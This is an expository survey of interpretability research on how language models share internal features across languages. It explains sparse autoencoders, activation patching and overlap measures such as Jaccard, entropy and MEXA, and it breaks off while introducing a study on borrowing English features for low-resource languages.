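# Where cross-lingual feature sharing breaks down in language models

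## Shared features across languages in a language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers often train these models on mostly English text, yet a single model can usually write French, Chinese and dozens of other languages. This appears to be partly because the model reuses internal parts across languages. The parts that respond to the idea of smallness in an English sentence often respond to the same idea in a French or Chinese one. This reuse is called cross-lingual feature sharing. Researchers have found it in many models, though they find it strong for some languages and words and weak or missing for others.

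### From text to features

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single bytes from a fixed list. Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, has a list of 32,000 tokens. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2's training text was 89.70% English and only 0.13% Chinese, though that was still 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese out of two trillion in total.

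The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 in the smallest Llama-2), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in that model). Each layer computes a change to each vector and adds it. A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at "bank" can take in information from "river" earlier in the sentence. The second works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, simple units that each output one number. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

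Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) mentions one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The common explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. On this account, a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a pattern across many numbers that can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. A feature is a direction that responds to one recognizable thing, such as smallness or French text.

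Researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that they train to rewrite the model's vectors. Given a vector x, the SAE expresses it as a sum:

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + ε

Each v is the direction of one feature, and the f in front of it is the strength of that feature on this text. The b is a constant, and ε is whatever the SAE failed to reproduce. Training pushes nearly all the f values to zero, which is why the SAE is called "sparse". Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used SAEs with about 262,000 features on Gemma 3 4B, a Google model whose vectors have 2,560 numbers. Only 100 to 150 features were active at a time. Researchers label each feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, since nobody specifies in advance what it should stand for.

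Nothing in the leftover ε can show up as a feature. On a scale where 1 means perfect reconstruction, the Gemma SAEs reached 0.90 to 0.96, while a comparable set for Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.26 to 0.55. Claims about features in the Llama model therefore cover much less of what it computes.

A shared feature responds to the same meaning in two or more languages, such as "small", "petit" and "小". A language-specific feature is active almost exclusively on text in one language or script. A model could in principle keep a separate set of features for every language, and the experiments below test how far real models depart from that.

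### The opposite of "small"

The best-known worked example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model it released in October 2024. The researchers gave the model the same prompt in English, French and Chinese, asking for the opposite of "small". They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. It replaces the model's neurons with features (30 million here) so that researchers can follow the effect of one feature on the next.

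The model reached the answer in much the same way in all three languages. Features for small size became active at the word for "small", and features for antonyms became active at the end of the prompt. Together they activated features for largeness. A separate set of features tracked the language of the text, including one for an opening quotation mark in French and a counterpart for Chinese. These combined with the largeness features only near the end of the computation. In the French prompt, the combination produced the French word for "large".

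Lindsey and colleagues marked 27 features in these diagrams as multilingual, and 20 of them were active on all three prompts. But only 10 had enough influence on the answer to remain in the simplified diagrams for all three. So a feature can be active in every language and still influence the answer more in one than in another.

A feature can be active without affecting the output, so the team also tested what happened when they swapped features. They suppressed the antonym features and put in synonym features from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in French for the French prompt and in Chinese for the Chinese one. Next they replaced the smallness features with features for heat, again from English, and got the opposite of "hot" in each language. Exchanging the language features changed the language of the answer without changing its meaning. These swaps required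 amplifying features beyond their natural strength, and the team ran the synonym features at six times that level. But the synonym swap began to work at about four times the natural level in every language, as one would expect if all three shared a single mechanism.

To check that the pattern went beyond a few short prompts, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. At each layer, they measured how far the active features overlapped between a paragraph and its translation, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap was high in the middle layers and low near the first and last layers. Haiku also shared more features than a smaller model did, and the gain was especially notable for the pairs without a common alphabet, English-Chinese and French-Chinese. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*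 (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the proportion of features Haiku shares between languages is more than twice that of the smaller model.

English still has a privileged place. The features for largeness have stronger direct links to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, which depend more on extra features that select the word in the right language. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output of a multilingual representation.

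The researchers are cautious about generalizing from this. Their method gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as selected successes that prove a mechanism exists. English, French and Chinese also all have enormous amounts of written text, so the experiment shows what a model can do under close to the best conditions a language can offer.

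Grammar provides similar evidence across more languages. Brinkmann and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layer of two models, the mostly English Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. For each language, they trained simple classifiers to recognize grammatical properties, such as plural number or past tense, from the model's activity, then identified the 32 features that most influenced each classifier. The overlap between languages reached 50% for some properties, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the Llama-3 classifiers' average accuracy to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. The researchers caution that some features they observed had a large effect on a classifier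 but much less effect on the text the model wrote.

### Where in the model the sharing sits

Lindsey and colleagues measured low overlap between languages in the first and last layers and high overlap in the middle layers, which fits a pattern that earlier work had found with other methods. Early layers process the input's specific words and script, middle layers represent much of the meaning in a form that several languages share, and the last layers turn that meaning into words of a particular language.

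Researchers can see this with the logit lens. A model normally converts vectors into token scores only after the last layer, but the vectors have the same length at every layer, so researchers can apply that step early and see which token scores highest at a middle layer. Wendler and colleagues did this with Llama-2 on a prompt that called for the Chinese translation of the French "fleur". The English word "flower" scored highest in the middle layers, and the Chinese character 花 scored highest only near the end. Over many such prompts, neither the Chinese nor the English word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and that of the Chinese word overtook it and rose steeply over the last five layers.

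Wendler and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the middle layers work with concepts rather than words, and represent those concepts in a way that is closer to English than to other languages. This claim is weaker than saying the model translates everything into English first. The logit lens cannot easily distinguish between the two, because it can only express a vector as tokens from the model's vocabulary.

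*LangFIR* (2026) found that the density of language-specific features in Llama 3.1 8B dips in the middle layers and recovers in later ones. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a similar pattern across English, Arabic, German, French and Chinese, with multilingual features in the middle layers and language-specific features on either side. It also reports that determiners and prepositions, such as "the" and "of", are an exception because their circuits remain largely language-specific throughout the model.

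The logit lens shows which token a vector resembles. To learn what the vector causes, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, copy internal activity from the first run into the second, and see how the second output changes. If something from the first prompt appears in the second output, the copied activity must have carried it. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) copied activity from a German-to-Italian translation prompt into a French-to-Chinese prompt about a different word. They took the results as evidence that a concept can move between prompts independently of its language.

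Qian and Scherrer used the same technique to work out the order of events when a model translates. They collected sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the vector at the end of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the vector from a good run on an unrelated sentence. If both vectors have the same effect, that effect cannot come from the content of the sentence.

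In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, patching at layers 15 and 16 switched the output to English regardless of which sentence the vector came from. From layer 17 on, the vector from the matching sentence did better than one from an unrelated sentence. A reading test showed the same change. With the matching vector, the model's accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while the unrelated vector left it near the 25% expected from random guessing. Specific target languages other than English mostly took effect around layers 22 to 24. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order at somewhat different depths. The experiment changed only one position in the text, so it could have missed signals that travel through other positions, but it is fairly strong evidence of an ordering at the point where the answer begins.

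Martins and Dunn (2026) question the layered picture in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* They trained a classifier to identify about 200 languages from the sentence vectors of Llama 3.2 1B. It scored 0.91 out of 1 at the first layer and at least 0.88 at all 16 layers. Even in the middle of the model, at least 98% of the Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences they compared were closest to the average for their own language, although all three sets had the same content. Martins and Dunn prefer to describe layers as expressing language identity more or less strongly, rather than as having or lacking it.

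That seems right and is compatible with shared features. One vector can contain a feature for smallness and another for French, and a language classifier needs only the second. The result does rule out the looser claim that the middle layers contain no information about which language the text is in. It comes from a single model of about one billion parameters, though. If sharing grows with scale, as Anthropic's comparison suggests, a larger model might give a somewhat different balance.

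### Outside the easy cases

Much of this evidence comes from cases that suit the methods. Wendler and colleagues needed words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, which left them with 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns. "Small" and "large" are everyday words with close equivalents in all three languages Anthropic studied. The grammar study used the 23 languages that Aya-23's developers had chosen to support.

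There are already signs that this pattern breaks down just outside this range. When Qian and Scherrer looked at translation into Kashmiri, which Gemma handles very badly, language and content switched at the same layer instead of separately. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a finding that text in a non-Latin language activates a largely different set of language-associated features when it is rewritten in Latin letters, although the words are the same. One open question is whether the model uses the shared features at all for languages with a tiny fraction of the text that French has. Another is how it handles a word that the tokenizer breaks into many pieces, a concept that other languages have no word for, or a question whose right answer depends on the asker's country.

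## How overlap is measured and what counts as a breakdown

Sharing between languages is a matter of degree. To show that it fails in Kashmiri, a researcher needs to measure how much a model's activity overlaps between a Kashmiri sentence and its English translation, and compare that with the overlap between two unrelated sentences. The most useful measures are Jaccard overlap, which compares two sentences; language entropy, which describes a single feature; and MEXA, which scores a whole language.

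### Jaccard overlap

To compute Jaccard overlap, researchers run a sentence through the model, take the vector at the last token in some layer, and pass it through an SAE. They then list every feature whose strength exceeds a small threshold. Call that list F(s) for sentence s. The overlap between sentences s and t is

J(s, t) = (number of features in both F(s) and F(t)) / (number of features in at least one of them)

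The result runs from 0, for no features in common, to 1, for identical lists.

Suppose two sentences have 50 active features each and share 37. Then 50 + 50 − 37 = 63 features are active on at least one sentence, so J = 37/63 = 0.59. If they share only 22, J = 22/78 = 0.28. Even unrelated sentences can score 0.28, which is what Karne (2026) measured in *One Language, Two Scripts* for pairs of unrelated Serbian sentences, one in Latin letters and one in Cyrillic. The same sentence in both scripts scored 0.58. Presumably much of the overlap between unrelated sentences comes from features for things like Serbian text or the end of a sentence. When one unrelated sentence was Serbian and the other English, the score was 0.19.

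This baseline also varies by model. In the smallest Gemma model that Karne tested (270 million parameters), unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts scored about 0.42. In the largest (27 billion), they scored about 0.21, so a score of 0.45 would be barely distinguishable from chance in the small model but good evidence of sharing in the large one.

Interpreting an overlap score also requires an upper reference point, such as the overlap between two wordings of a sentence in the same language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, a larger follow-up by the same researcher, used 300 sentences and matched the baseline to each comparison by choosing an unrelated sentence of nearly the same length in the appropriate language and script. In Gemma 3 27B, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39, against 0.13 for unrelated pairs. Two English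 wordings of the same sentence reached only 0.63, so the English-Russian pairs were about halfway between unrelated sentences and a rewording in the same language. The scores separated cleanly from the baselines only when overlap was measured at the last token, not when it was averaged over all the tokens.

A single overlap score can hide many failures by individual features. The follow-up took features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then counted how often each stayed inactive on other versions of that sentence. At layer 53 of 62, these features stayed inactive on 7.3% of English rewordings but 30.1% of Serbian versions. This gap is an upper bound, since the selection favored features that work in English and Russian. A more general feature may also have been active in place of the missing one, in which case the model lost some precision but not the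 whole meaning. As Karne notes, overlap alone does not show that shared features affect the output.

### Language entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a feature's activity is spread over languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* computes it from 600,000 short pieces of text, each 16 tokens long, divided equally among five languages. If a feature is active on at least one token of a piece, that piece counts once for its language. Let p₁ be the share of these counts that come from the first language, p₂ the share from the second, and so on. For L languages, the normalized entropy is

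H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_L ln p_L) / ln L

where ln is the natural logarithm and a language with a share of zero adds nothing. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, and a feature that is equally active in all of them scores 1.

Scores between 0 and 1 are easy to misread. If a feature is equally active in English, French, German and Chinese but never in Arabic, each of the four shares is 1/4, so the normalized entropy is ln 4 / ln 5 = 0.86. Most readers would take 0.86 to mean that nearly all the languages share the feature, which is true in a sense but hides its complete absence in Arabic. The problem gets worse as a study adds languages. If a feature is equally active in nineteen of twenty languages and never in the other, the score is ln 19 / ln 20 = 0.98.

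Entropy also combines how many languages activate a feature with how evenly they do so. A feature that is active in all five languages, but gets 90% of its counts from English and 2.5% from each of the others, would score only 0.29. A feature that is active only in French and German, in equal amounts, would score 0.43. The five shares show the difference between these cases, so it is better to look at them than at the entropy alone.

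A feature can score high without tracking the same meaning in every language. A feature for commas, for example, would be active in all five languages and score close to 1. Jaccard overlap between translations is a better measure here because it compares texts with the same content.

### Cosine similarity and MEXA

Neither of these measures works without a feature dictionary, which is what researchers call an SAE or one of its relatives. It is possible to skip the dictionary and compare the model's vectors directly. The usual tool is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

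cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The dot product on top multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results, and |x| is the length of x.

A cosine of 0.95 between translations can overstate how well they are aligned, because a model's vectors often have a large component in common, whatever the text is about. Suppose every sentence vector consists of the same common part, of length 3, plus an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. For two unrelated sentences whose individual parts are also at right angles, the dot product is 9 and each vector has length √10, so the cosine is 9/10 = 0.90. If the individual parts of a translation pair have a cosine of 0.5, the dot product is 9.5 and the cosine of the full vectors is 9.5/10 = 0.95, only 0.05 higher than for the unrelated sentences.

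In *MEXA*, Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024) found this problem in real models. For each of more than a hundred languages, they computed the average cosine between English sentences and their translations, and the average between sentences that were not translations of each other. Across languages, the two averages had a correlation of 0.92 in Gemma 1 7B and 0.91 in Llama 1 7B, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. So a language with high cosines for translations usually had high cosines for non-translations too.

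Their alternative, MEXA, asks for a ranking. Take n sentences in a language together with their English translations and compute the cosine of every possible pair. A sentence passes if its cosine with its true translation is higher than its cosine with any other English sentence, and also higher than the cosine between that translation and any other sentence in the first language. MEXA is the fraction of sentences that pass. If cᵢⱼ is the cosine between sentence i in one language and sentence j in English, then

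MEXA = (1/n) × (number of i for which cᵢᵢ is greater than every cᵢⱼ and every cⱼᵢ with j ≠ i)

Here is an invented example with three Swahili sentences, where the true translations lie on the diagonal:

| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Swahili 2 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Swahili 3 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The first and third sentences pass. The second fails because Swahili 2 is closer to English 3 (0.93) than to its own translation (0.91). MEXA is therefore 2/3, even though the translations have an average cosine of 0.92. If another language had cosines of only 0.50 for translations and at most 0.30 for other pairs, its MEXA score would be perfect despite the much lower average cosine.

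With three sentences, luck is a serious problem, because each true pair has to rank above only four others and so passes by chance one time in five. With n sentences per language, the chance is 1/(2n − 1), or about 0.5% for the 100 that Kargaran and colleagues took from FLORES-200, a collection of professionally checked translations. They calculate that a score of 0.05 or more would occur by chance about 16 times in 100,000.

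Computing a MEXA score requires choosing how to combine a sentence's token vectors into one and how to combine scores across layers. Each token can take in information only from earlier ones, so a plain average would give too much influence to early tokens, whose vectors reflect little context. The researchers instead weight each token by its position, so the weights in a four-token sentence are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score over languages was 0.40 when they averaged the layers and 0.65 when they took the best layer for each language, so a MEXA score is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

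MEXA is more trustworthy than raw cosine because it predicts performance better. Kargaran and colleagues compared both with scores on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test that exists in over a hundred languages. The correlation with Belebele in Gemma 1 7B was 0.93 for MEXA and 0.77 for the cosine of translations, and in Llama 1 7B it was 0.84 and 0.65. These correlations do not prove that alignment produces good answers, since more training text in a language could easily improve both. The researchers call MEXA a rough estimate, and they tested it only on tasks where the model picks an answer rather than writing one.

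### Features that only look language-specific

MEXA does not use the feature dictionary, but the other two measures depend on it, and a dictionary can make a model look more divided by language than it is.

A dictionary trained on unbalanced text can make a language appear to lack features that the model does have. If nine-tenths of the text is English, a direction that matters mostly in Arabic has little effect on the total reconstruction error, so the dictionary may leave it out. To guard against this, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* trained its dictionaries on equal amounts of activity from five languages, even for a model whose own training text was 90% English.

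Even when the text is balanced, a dictionary can divide one mechanism among several features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed this in crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on two or more sets of activity at once. Each feature has one strength but a separate direction for each set. If the direction for one set has length zero, the feature contributes nothing there and looks specific to the other set. Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B before and after its training as a chat assistant. They found that, with the standard method of training crosscoders, most of the features that seemed to exist only in the chat model were artifacts.

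The first problem is that standard training penalizes the length of every direction to keep the dictionary sparse. In a simplified version with single numbers, suppose a concept contributes c to the activity and the dictionary represents it with d. If training minimizes (c − d)² + d, the best choice is d = c − 0.5, or zero when c is below 0.5. A concept that contributes 2 in English gets d = 1.5, but if it contributes 0.4 in French, it gets d = 0 there. The concept then looks exclusive to English, even though its contribution in French is a fifth as large. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

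Their other artifact, latent decoupling, occurs when the dictionary represents one concept in two different ways. For example, it might represent smallness with a single feature in English but with two in French, one for size and one for diminutives. The feature lists would then differ even though the model does the same thing in both languages. In the chat experiment, Minder and colleagues found pairs of features that pointed in exactly the same direction, although each feature in a pair appeared specific to a different version of the model.

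The test takes a feature that looks specific to one set and finds the multiple of it that best fits the activity in the other set, then divides this by the best multiple in its own set. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Repeating the fit on two parts of the activity distinguishes the artifacts. After shrinkage, the missing concept is in the part that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. After decoupling, it is in the part that other features already reconstruct. Replacing the length penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, made both problems much smaller.

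This compared two versions of a model rather than two languages. But the penalty would act the same way on languages, causing shrinkage when a concept is weaker in one language than in another.

Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026), in *CHRONOLENS*, built these precautions into a crosscoder for English, German, Italian, Polish and Turkish. They were studying how parliamentary language has changed since 1803, so most of their results have little to do with breakdowns in sharing, but their controls are useful. They used BatchTopK, rescaled each language's vectors so that no language would dominate training, and grouped sentences of similar length and broad policy topic. They called a feature shared if its longest direction in any language was at most four times its shortest, and specific if its longest was at least four times its second-longest. They then applied Minder and colleagues' test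 to every specific feature and relabelled it as shared if it also helped explain the activity in other languages.

These definitions leave a middle category, "mixed", for features that are neither shared nor specific to one language. A feature with equally long directions in four languages and none in the fifth is mixed, and that label makes it much easier to notice than an entropy of 0.86 does.

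Bhatia and colleagues' most important control is a second crosscoder trained on shuffled data. The main crosscoder receives sentences in sets of five, with a fixed slot for each language. In the shuffled version, any language can appear in any slot, so the slots do not differ systematically, and features that still look specific to one slot must come from the training procedure. The researchers trust their split between shared and specific features only if the main crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features as the shuffled one. Otherwise, they mark the analysis as unsupported and do not conclude that the languages are the same.

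That last rule seems right, since failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Passing doesn't prove there is a difference either, because half of the specific features in a crosscoder that only just passes could come from the procedure. The sentences are also not translations of each other, so a feature could look German only because German politicians talked about different things, even within the same broad topic. To find out whether a model represents the same meaning in the same way in two languages, researchers would need to run these controls on translated text.

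### Five kinds of breakdown

A difference that survives all these checks could still be any of several failures, which need different measures. The examples here are invented.

In the simplest case, the feature is missing. A model has a feature for drought that is active on the English, French and Hindi words, but the Wolof word activates only features for its spelling. Counting the feature's activations in each language shows this most directly, because the count for Wolof is zero, though the entropy across languages may still be high. Jaccard overlap can miss it. If the English sentence has 50 active features and the Wolof sentence has 49 of them and no others, the overlap is 0.98. MEXA may also miss it, because the remaining features could be enough to pick out the right translation. Many features have to be missing to bring either score down. When a feature seems to be missing, a researcher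 still needs to rule out a fault in the dictionary, for example by training a new one with more Wolof text.

The drought feature might instead be only weakly active in Wolof, reaching a strength of 2 where the English word reaches 10. Jaccard overlap would then count the feature as shared if the threshold is 1, but as missing in Wolof if the threshold is 3. The best check is to compare the strengths directly. Entropy can also help if researchers compute it twice, once on a broad sample of text and once on only the hundred passages where the feature is strongest. A feature that is active in every language but strongest in English will have high entropy on the broad sample and low entropy on the hundred passages.

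Weak feature responses may be quite common. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* compares the features of small multilingual models before and after further training on Arabic, Chinese or German. The features that changed most were largely in the late layers, and they became stronger. The researchers attribute the earlier poor performance partly to weak late-layer features and weak groups of features in the middle layers, and see less evidence that whole circuits were missing. This is reasonable, though extra training could also improve a model by strengthening features that hadn't caused the poor performance.

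Alignment may also appear only in later layers. In a model with 16 layers, German sentences might reach a MEXA score of 0.9 at layer 7 and stay there through layer 15, while Tamil sentences reach it only at layer 13. If both score zero in all earlier layers, their best scores are the same. Their averages differ, at 0.51 for German and 0.17 for Tamil, but a language that scored 0.17 at every layer would have the same average as Tamil. Only layer-by-layer scores show that Tamil becomes well aligned with just a few layers left to use that alignment. Jaccard overlap can show the same delay if researchers compute it at each layer. *Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026) reports such a delay in 16-layer models, where English and German first reached 0.90 at layer 13 with one tokenizer and at layer 10 with another.

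Alignment does not always lead to a correct answer. A model might correctly answer "mercury" when asked in English which metal is liquid at room temperature, but answer "iron" when asked in Tamil, even though the two questions produce almost the same middle-layer activity. None of the three measures can detect this failure, because they all describe the representation of the question, which is well aligned. Researchers also have to compare the answers, then use activation patching to find where the two runs diverge. Better alignment may also fail to improve learning. Von Rad and colleagues found that cross-lingual transfer barely changed when a better tokenizer raised alignment.

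Alignment with English may also do little to improve performance in other languages when a model does poorly in English itself. Kargaran and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with OLMo 1.7 7B, which was trained on more heavily English text. Llama 2 was somewhat better aligned across languages, with a best-layer MEXA average of 0.25 to OLMo's 0.20. But on Belebele, where guessing gives 25%, Llama 2 scored 30% in languages other than English, while OLMo scored 36%. Kargaran and colleagues point to Llama 2's weak English, in which it scored 48% to OLMo's 77%.

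The remaining failure is too much sharing, where the model merges meanings that should stay apart. Suppose a language has one word for rain that saves a harvest and another for rain that ruins it, and the model represents both with the features it uses for the English word "rain". The model might then congratulate a farmer who reports the second kind. The usual measures are misleading here. The merged features are active in both languages, so entropy and the overlap with an English sentence about rain are both high. MEXA is likely to be high too, since the other sentences in the test are probably about other topics.

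Researchers can look for a merger by comparing two sentences within the language that differ only in the word for rain. An overlap near 1 would suggest that the model has lost the distinction at that point. They can also make MEXA harder by adding near misses to the English sentences, such as one about a ruined harvest next to one about a saved harvest. The general problem is that all three measures treat more sharing as better. Kargaran and colleagues acknowledge that answers in different languages do not always need to agree, and recommend tests designed for a particular language or culture in such cases.

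## Languages with little training text

Any of these breakdowns could occur in a language with very little training text. The model may also read the language reasonably well but be unable to write it, and none of the overlap measures can detect this difference.

"Low-resource" is a loose term. *LingBench++* (Lian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale that runs from class 0, for languages with almost no usable data, to class 5, for languages such as German and Japanese. Almost 90% of the world's languages are in class 0. Researchers who study the internals of models tend to work on languages in much higher classes. Some of the studies below classify Hindi, Korean or Vietnamese as lower-resource, though all three are in class 4. Marathi is in class 2 and Malayalam in class 1.

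### How strongly features respond

Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for weak feature responses in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. They used English as a reference and split nine other languages into two groups. Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian were the high-resource group. Indonesian, Catalan, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam were the medium-to-low-resource group. Each layer had an SAE with 16,384 features, and the researchers compared the average strength of these features between the groups:

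gap = 100 × (average in high-resource group − average in other group) / (average in high-resource group)

The gap in average feature strength between the high-resource languages and the other group peaked at 26.27% in layer 6 and was still 19.89% in layer 25. If features averaged a strength of 10 in the high-resource languages, they would average about 7.4 in the other group at layer 6 and 8.0 at layer 25.

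Test scores fell much further. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma scored 53.67% in English but 26.34% in Malayalam and 26.16% in Marathi, close to what guessing would give. Yet the cosine similarity between English phrases and their translations mostly stayed above 0.7 in all nine languages. Sin and colleagues conclude that features can be weak even when the vectors are similar. That may be true, but a cosine of 0.7 doesn't show that the vectors were usefully similar, since unrelated phrases can have cosines nearly as high.

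The bigger problem is how they chose the phrases. They started with the English text that most activates each feature and kept phrases on which the feature reached at least 80% of its maximum activation. They cut each phrase to its strongest token and up to three tokens on either side, then machine-translated the result into the other nine languages. This gave them about six million phrases.

This procedure would make other languages look weaker than English even in a model that treated them all alike. Suppose a feature for drought has a strength of 50 on one English phrase and 35 on most other English phrases about drought. Only the first phrase enters the sample, perhaps because its wording happens to suit the feature. A Marathi translation with a strength of 35 then looks 30% weaker, although it is as strong as an ordinary English phrase.

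Selection of this kind should lower the results for Spanish and Marathi by similar amounts, so it can't fully explain a gap between two groups of translated languages. Translation errors might explain more of it. A seven-token fragment gives a translation program little context, and the program probably chooses the wrong word more often in Malayalam than in Spanish. Some features also respond to particular English words or spellings, and Spanish has many more words that resemble English ones than Malayalam does. Sin and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors may have biased the comparison. A fairer comparison would begin with text by Malayalam speakers and include English rewordings as a baseline.

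The researchers also tried to close the gap through training. They used LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged, to minimize

|u − v| + α‖u − u₀‖²

Here u is the activity on an English phrase, v is the activity on its translation, and u₀ is the activity on the English phrase before training. The first term brings u and v closer together, and the second, weighted by α, keeps u close to u₀. At layer 20, activity rose by 87.69% in Malayalam and 93.87% in Marathi, while English kept about 91% of its original activity. But the ARC-Challenge score in Malayalam rose by only 1.44 points, to about 27.8%.

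The increase in activity is weak evidence by itself because the training was designed to produce it. The test score is more informative, and at 27.8% the model is still mostly guessing. If weak features were the main reason for its failures in Malayalam, nearly doubling their strength should have helped more. The training may have raised some features on Malayalam text in general, whether or not the text had the relevant meaning. Comparing feature overlap between translations with overlap between unrelated sentences, before and after training, would help test this. Activity also rose by 70.08% in Russian and 66.93% in Chinese, which the study treated as high-resource languages, so the training did much more than repair a deficit in the weaker languages.

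### Questions a model gets right only in English

Averages for a whole language cannot show whether poor alignment contributed to a particular wrong answer, so *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured alignment separately for each question. It used three tests, on reading comprehension, short-story endings, and everyday cause and effect, in 24 languages other than English.

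Their Discriminative Alignment Index, or DALI, works on questions with a fixed set of options. In their example, the premise is "I am a cat" and the possible endings are "Meow!" and "Woof!". Attaching each ending to the premise gives two English texts, E₁ and E₂, and doing the same in French gives F₁ and F₂. DALI is 1 if both matching pairs are more similar than both mismatched pairs:

cos(E₁, F₁) and cos(E₂, F₂) > cos(E₁, F₂) and cos(E₂, F₁)

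Otherwise, it is 0. A question would still pass one time in six if the four cosines fell in random order, so Ravisankar and colleagues also defined a strict version. It also requires each matching pair to be more similar than the two English texts are to each other and than the two French texts are to each other. At layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, 92.9% of the Hindi story questions passed the ordinary test but only 64.9% passed the strict one.

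The researchers then compared questions that a model answered correctly in both languages with questions that it answered correctly only in English. Leaving out the questions it failed in English removes many that are too hard for it. They made 33 comparisons in Llama 3.1 8B, applying three alignment measures (the two versions of DALI and a version of MEXA) to 11 combinations of language and test. In 30 of the 33, alignment was higher for the questions it answered correctly in both languages. Eight of these differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce one or two. Because the three measures are closely related, these results are weaker evidence than 33 independent comparisons would be.

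A long or awkward question could lower alignment and also make an error more likely, even if low alignment doesn't cause errors. To test for a causal link, Ravisankar and colleagues used activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B. They rewrote each question so that the model had to answer with a letter, then patched the vector at one position from the English run into the run in another language.

Llama answered 148 of the reading questions correctly in English but wrongly in Italian. Patching the second-to-last token had little effect before layer 14, but at that layer it corrected 102 of the 148 answers. The effect faded in the late layers, presumably because the necessary information had already reached the last token. Patching the last token began to work at about layer 16 and corrected nearly every answer by the final layer, which is trivial because the final vector determines the answer.

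Some of these corrections had little to do with the question. As a control, the researchers copied a vector from an unrelated English question whose correct answer had the same letter. At layer 14, the control also corrected 41 of the 102 answers, so counting all 102 would have overstated the effect considerably. The other 61 changed only when the vector came from the same question in English, so the question's content must have mattered for those.

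These results show that the later layers of the Italian run could produce the right answer once they received the right vector. For those 61 questions, something had gone wrong by layer 14, or at least information was missing at the intervention position. English and Italian also seem to share enough of their representations for an English vector to be useful in the middle of an Italian run.

But the experiment does not establish that the model encoded the Italian incorrectly. By layer 14, the English run may have already computed which option was correct, and copying its vector would carry that answer into the Italian run. The control rules out a simple preference for the letter "B", but not a representation of the correct option's content. The Italian run might have encoded the question correctly and still failed to find the answer. Patching earlier positions, such as the end of the passage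 before the question, might help to separate these explanations. Copying the Italian vector into the English run would also be useful, since a defective vector should make the English answer wrong.

Ravisankar and colleagues patched seven languages that Llama officially supports. Hindi and Thai had the lowest scores on the reading test, at 55.4% each against 80.3% for English, yet both have far more text than most languages. For a language in class 0, the English vector might have no effect because the model processes the language too poorly to use it, or it might help even more. The experiment gives little reason to expect one outcome over the other.

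### Borrowing features from English

Patching replaces a whole vector, which may contain the solution to the question. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) instead strengthened only a small set of features while a model was reasoning in Thai, Korean, Vietnamese or Swahili, to test whether it already had abilities it wasn't using in those languages.

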